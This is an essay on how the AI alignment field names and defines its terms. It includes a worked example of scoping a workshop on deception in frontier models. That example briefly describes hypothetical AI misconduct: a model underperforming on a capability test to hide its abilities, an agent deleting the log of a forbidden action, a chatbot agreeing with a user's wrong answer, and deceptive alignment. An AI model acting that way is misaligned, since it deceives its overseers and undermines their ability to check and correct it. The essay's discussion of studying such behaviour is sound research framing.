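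In *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?*, a forum writer called Roko proposed two new words. "Aimability" means making AI systems that do what their creator, developer, owner or user intends, whether or not that is good. "Goalcraft" means choosing the goals that lead to the best outcomes. In Roko's Twitter polls, people had split about evenly over which of these "alignment" meant. To show why one word was not enough, Roko imagined a field called "Gud Car Studies" that included both engine designers and satellite navigation programmers, although designing an engine has little to do with deciding where to drive.

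Roko also wanted to change what people worked on. A researcher on aimability can improve a score and publish a paper, and Roko feared that if the choice of goals had no name, few people would study it and extremists might end up making the choice. But by Roko's own account, MIRI's early writing called it "Friendliness content", and the community concentrated on aimability anyway.

The definition of "aimability" also leaves two old problems unsolved. It lists the creator, developer, owner and user as if they all wanted the same thing, so it doesn't settle whose intent counts. And because it refers to what a system does, it doesn't distinguish a system that tries and fails from one that doesn't try.

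Neither word seems to have spread far. The post drew two comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, one of which suggested a different pair, "technical" and "game-theoretic" alignment.

### Adding a qualifier

A commenter on So8res's 2022 post thought "AGI safety" was "plausibly the least bad option". Some people were using "AI alignment" for making very weak AIs do what we want, while others used it for matching an AI to the values of a person or of humanity, which left out useful work such as testing systems in a sandbox. The commenter also described three ways people might abuse or misunderstand "AGI safety".

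- A developer could succeed at "safety" by keeping its AGI too weak to be useful. The commenter replied that "AGI" ought to imply a certain level of power, unless that term was itself "sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill", which had not happened much yet.
- The term leaves out systems that could transform the world without being AGI, such as a large collection of narrow AI services. The commenter didn't expect such systems to arrive and was happy to leave them out.
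- People could mistake avoiding catastrophe for the whole goal. The commenter therefore used "safe and beneficial AGI" for the larger project and kept "AGI safety" for making AGIs that don't kill everyone.

The reply that "AGI" would exclude work on weak systems has held up worst. People now disagree about the threshold for "AGI", so a company that sets a low one could call work on its current chatbot "AGI safety". Since Trump's order, "superintelligence" would be an even worse qualifier. Before adding a qualifier, a group should check whether people still agree on what it means.

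A qualifier can also affect funding. In the discussion of "AI accidents", one participant wanted to keep "AI safety" and "AGI safety" apart because progress on the first might not help the second. The contributor who had proposed "accidents" replied that people already disliked working on AGI safety, so money was more likely to reach it if the two shared a field. This is a good reason for a group that depends on general science funders to be cautious about adding a qualifier, but it matters less if the group's funder already asks for catastrophic-risk work.

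"Intent" and "outcome" narrow "alignment" by specifying what has to go right. They are clear to readers who know that both exist, but writers tend to drop the qualifier after the first page or leave it out of the title, and readers then take "alignment" to mean whichever they prefer. *Don't call it AI alignment* quotes Bensinger saying that "AI alignment" is a good term for the technical side of getting good outcomes from AI, though it collides with Russell's "value alignment" and Christiano's "intent alignment".

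### Defining the word at first use

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) describes 18 obstacles to making language models trustworthy. It could not avoid the disputed words, which are in its title, so it defines three of them near the start.

- Alignment means intent alignment, and the intent that counts is that of the model's developer.
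- A system is safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harms. This takes in how people deploy the system. It leaves out intentional harm and does not say what counts as harm.
- Assurance is any way of providing evidence that a system is safe or aligned, such as tests of its behaviour or an understanding of how it works inside.

These few sentences settle several disputes in the field. Readers know whose intent counts and that an aligned model can still be dangerous. Having a separate word for evidence of alignment also avoids the ambiguity that Krueger describes in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*.

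Other authors define "alignment" differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines it as ensuring that AI systems do what we want and keep doing it as they become more capable. It divides the problem into specification ("did we tell it the right thing to do?") and generalisation, where a system learns to pursue something other than what its makers intended. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) says the core question is whether AI systems behave as humans intend. The assistant that books the wrong flight by mistake can be aligned under Anwar and colleagues' definition, but not under either of these.

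The choice of definition can reverse a judgement about whether research helps. *Position*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes three concepts of AI alignment and argues that some realistic interventions promote alignment under one concept and set it back under another. For example, training a model to obey its developer more reliably improves intent alignment, but it makes a good outcome less likely if the developer is planning a coup.

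A definition also doesn't reach people who see only a paper's title. LaCroix and colleagues give the example of a well-known paper on "chain-of-thought" prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The paper left open whether the model was actually reasoning, but its title includes the phrase "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models". Many more people will have seen the title than the caveat. A definition therefore works best for readers who open the document, such as reviewers and grant applicants.

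### Naming the specific problem

Christiano usually doesn't use an umbrella term. He describes his goal as "figuring out how to build an AI that won't deliberately kill us", and uses shorter words for the technical problems he thinks are relevant to it, such as alignment, robustness and interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model). Krueger similarly advises describing each technical project by what it does. Both approaches separate the description of the work from the argument that it matters.

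LaCroix and colleagues go further and would replace many of the technical words too. They ask researchers to choose precise, literal descriptions over metaphors, especially when journalists or officials are likely to repeat the wording. When introducing a technical idea, they prefer a word without everyday associations to a familiar one with a new meaning. They trace this advice to the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 about programmers giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND. He suggested calling such a part G0034 and seeing whether anyone would still believe it understood something.

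Their appendix translates common terms for use with the press and policymakers, though they accept that shorthand may be unavoidable among specialists. An "agent" becomes a model in a control loop with memory, tools and a way of selecting tasks, which is clear and useful. "Scheming" becomes "goal-conditioned text produced under certain prompts or incentives", which describes a chatbot's reply better than it describes an agent that breaks into another company's servers. "Superintelligence" becomes a speculative, non-existent "scaling trajectory", which is a more literal description but still takes a side in a dispute about the future.

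Specific terms drift as well. "Hallucination" now means that a language model has made something up, but computer scientists working on images in 1985 and 1999 used it approvingly for detail that an algorithm added to a picture. According to Gekker and colleagues, "AI security" used to mean mostly defending narrow systems, such as image classifiers, against trick inputs and corrupted training data. It came to include protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and containing potentially malicious agents. Changes in the systems can explain this shift without anyone having captured the term.

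The larger drawback of a stated definition is that a sentence works poorly as the name of a journal, a degree or a job, so other people will supply a shorter name if the group does not. If fifty groups each describe the goal in their own words, someone searching for their work has to guess fifty phrases.

### Maintaining a shared taxonomy

Gekker and colleagues want the field to standardise its key terms. They note, for example, that "control" can mean the general problem of steering AI or a specific set of guardrails for AGI. Their proposals include a glossary that lists rival definitions side by side, workshops for researchers from different communities, large surveys of how people use the terms, and tests of whether the new definitions improve understanding. They also suggest looking for ambiguous terms in AI laws, where a misunderstanding could do the most damage.

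Standard terminology ranked ninth on their list of the ten most cost-effective priorities. They calculated cost-effectiveness by dividing a project's average importance score by the product of the effort it would take and one more than the number of existing projects of the same kind. A project of modest importance can therefore rank highly if it is easy and few similar projects exist. Terminology scored 15.20 for importance, against 35.20 for the tenth most important priority and 46.89 for the most important.

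Even the 15.20 average is shaky. Experts gave marks from 1 to 5, which the researchers converted to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a single top mark on a panel of 14 adds about seven points to the average. The ranking supports spending a little on terminology but doesn't justify a stronger conclusion.

Gekker and colleagues warn against standardising too early, because some disputes over words are really about assumptions or goals, and a glossary should document those disputes rather than present them as settled. They also say that a project needs a plan for adoption and upkeep, but they don't name a body to do the work. Without a host like the one the drowning specialists had, a glossary of AI terms could easily become another set of definitions that authors ignore.

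| Option | Situation it suits | Early sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| New word | No existing phrase carries the distinction, and a group will keep using the word for years | Only its inventors use it, or they have to explain it every time |
| Qualifier | Readers know the main word but confuse two meanings of it | Titles and talks drop the qualifier |
| Stated definition | Readers open the document, as reviewers and applicants do | People cite the title for claims that the definition rules out |
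| Specific problem | The work has one subject, such as deception | Other people give the group an umbrella name |
| Shared taxonomy | Several communities must use the same terms, for example in a law | Nobody has updated it for a year, or a rival appears |

### Making the choice in order

A group can combine these options, and should usually start with those that need the least cooperation. Following the order below keeps it from choosing a name first and finding reasons afterwards.

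1. **Diagnose the trouble.** Write down five actual misunderstandings from the past year, such as an application for the wrong kind of work. Then ask whether outsiders captured the word, nobody defined it, or the field broadened it on purpose. A group that can't find five should probably keep the word.
2. **Write the boundary as a test.** Put it as a question that a stranger could answer from an abstract, without knowing what the authors believe about extinction. Have two people sort 20 abstracts separately.
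3. **Estimate adoption.** List the neighbouring groups that would want the name, what they would gain, and who could refuse them.
4. **Count the costs.** Estimate how many older papers a search for the new name would miss, and ask a few outsiders what they think the name means.
5. **Choose the least change that works.** Starting with a stated definition, take the first option that would have prevented most of the misunderstandings in step 1.
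6. **Keep the old word as a keyword.** Put it in the abstract, where databases will find it.

The agreement between readers in step 2 needs a correction for chance, because two people who guess will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. Suppose the two readers agree on 18 of the 20 abstracts, or 90%. If each puts half the abstracts inside the boundary, chance alone would give 50% agreement, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. If each puts 16 inside, chance would give 68%, and kappa falls to about 0.69. The sample should therefore include plenty of papers from just outside the boundary, so that the readers can't agree simply by putting nearly everything inside it.

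### A workshop on deception in frontier models

Suppose a research group ran a "Workshop on AI Alignment" last year and wants a better name for the next one. The group is interested in whether the most capable models mislead the people who oversee them. Of last year's 60 submissions, 35 were about making chatbots' answers match users' preferences, and one invited speaker prepared a talk on whose values AI should follow.

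The authors and the speaker were all using established meanings of "alignment", and nobody had co-opted the word. A narrower scope would have helped, so the group drafts a test: "Does the paper study, detect or prevent a model's giving its overseers false or incomplete information about its actions, abilities or aims, when there is evidence that the model had the true information?" The group then tries the question on six invented submissions.

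| Submission | Inside? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model fails a test of dangerous abilities but passes when it has no reason to hide them | Yes | It misleads its overseers about what it can do |
| An agent deletes the log of an action that its developer had forbidden | Yes | It hides what it has done |
| A chatbot invents a court case | No | Nothing suggests that it had the right information |
| Criminals use a model to write fraudulent emails | No | The victims are not the model's overseers |
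| A chatbot agrees with a user's wrong answer | Unclear | The user may or may not count as an overseer |
| Researchers order a model to lie, then test a lie detector on it | Unclear | The researchers already know the truth |

The organisers can settle the unclear cases in two sentences. They might count users as overseers only when their ratings help train the model. They might also accept experiments in which researchers told the model to lie, whether or not the authors claim the results carry over to spontaneous lies.

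The test leaves out extinction because including it would make the test depend on a forecast. The organisers can ask authors to state their own forecast in a sentence, without using it to reject papers.

The next consideration is who else might adopt the word. Researchers who study fraud, invented facts or persuasion might want to present at a workshop on deception, but the programme committee can turn them away. If a chair spent five minutes on each of 40 such papers, screening them would take a little over three hours. Companies are less likely to stretch "deception" than "alignment", since few would want to advertise a product with a word that suggests it lies.

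Earlier work is harder to find because it uses "scheming" or "deceptive alignment", which refers to a model that behaves well in training while hiding different aims, and because searching for "deception" alone also brings up many psychology papers. Newcomers will understand "deception" easily, though LaCroix and colleagues would object that it suggests a human-like intention. The test partly answers this objection because it describes the behaviour in terms of false information and evidence, without requiring anyone to decide what the model meant. Gekker and colleagues use "frontier AI" for the most capable general-purpose systems at or near the leading edge, so a model can leave the category within a year or two while the paper about it is still useful. The call should therefore say whether experiments on older or smaller models qualify.

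Adding a definition under last year's title would probably not have prevented most of the misdirected submissions, because many people see only a forwarded title. "Intent alignment" would have been misleading, since a test for deception doesn't change what a model is trying to do. Naming the specific problem would have worked, so the group chooses the title "Deception in Frontier Models", puts its question directly underneath, and never needs to consider a new word. It lists "AI alignment", "AI safety", "scheming" and "deceptive alignment" as keywords.

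A bigger event could reasonably decide otherwise. Language Log's *Alignment* quotes a call for papers from AAAI-26, a large AI conference with a special track on AI alignment. The call keeps the broad term "alignment" and sets the scope with a list of topics that begins with value alignment and reward modelling and is introduced as "including but not limited to". An open-ended list gives reviewers no grounds for rejecting a paper as off topic, but a track that wants to attract researchers from the whole field may not need to.

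### What to check after two years

The organisers should write down what would count as failure before the first workshop, while they have no results to defend.

| Check | How to do it | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the name | Take the 50 most recent documents that use it and count those by people with no tie to the organisers | Almost none, or mostly companies describing products |
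| Whether outsiders can sort papers | Give five people from other fields 20 abstracts, with only the name to go by, then repeat with the test question | They do little better than chance even with the question |
| Whether searchers find the work | Ask a new student to find ten papers that the organisers have chosen in advance | The student misses the ones from before the change |
| Whether the scope is drifting | Compare the share of submissions outside the boundary with the first year's | The share rises, or the committee has begun to accept them |
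| Whether insiders still use it | Look at the organisers' own talks and grant applications | They have gone back to "alignment" |

With 20 abstracts, one different answer moves a person's score by five percentage points, so small changes in these numbers mean little. People who have just sorted the abstracts by name will remember them, so a fresh set of 20 is better for the test question.

The sorting exercise can separate the effect of the name from the effect of the definition. If outsiders sort well with the name alone, journalists and applicants can probably rely on it too. If they sort well only with the question, the organisers should print it wherever the name appears. If they sort no better with the question, the problem is the boundary, and the group should go back to step 2 before considering another name.
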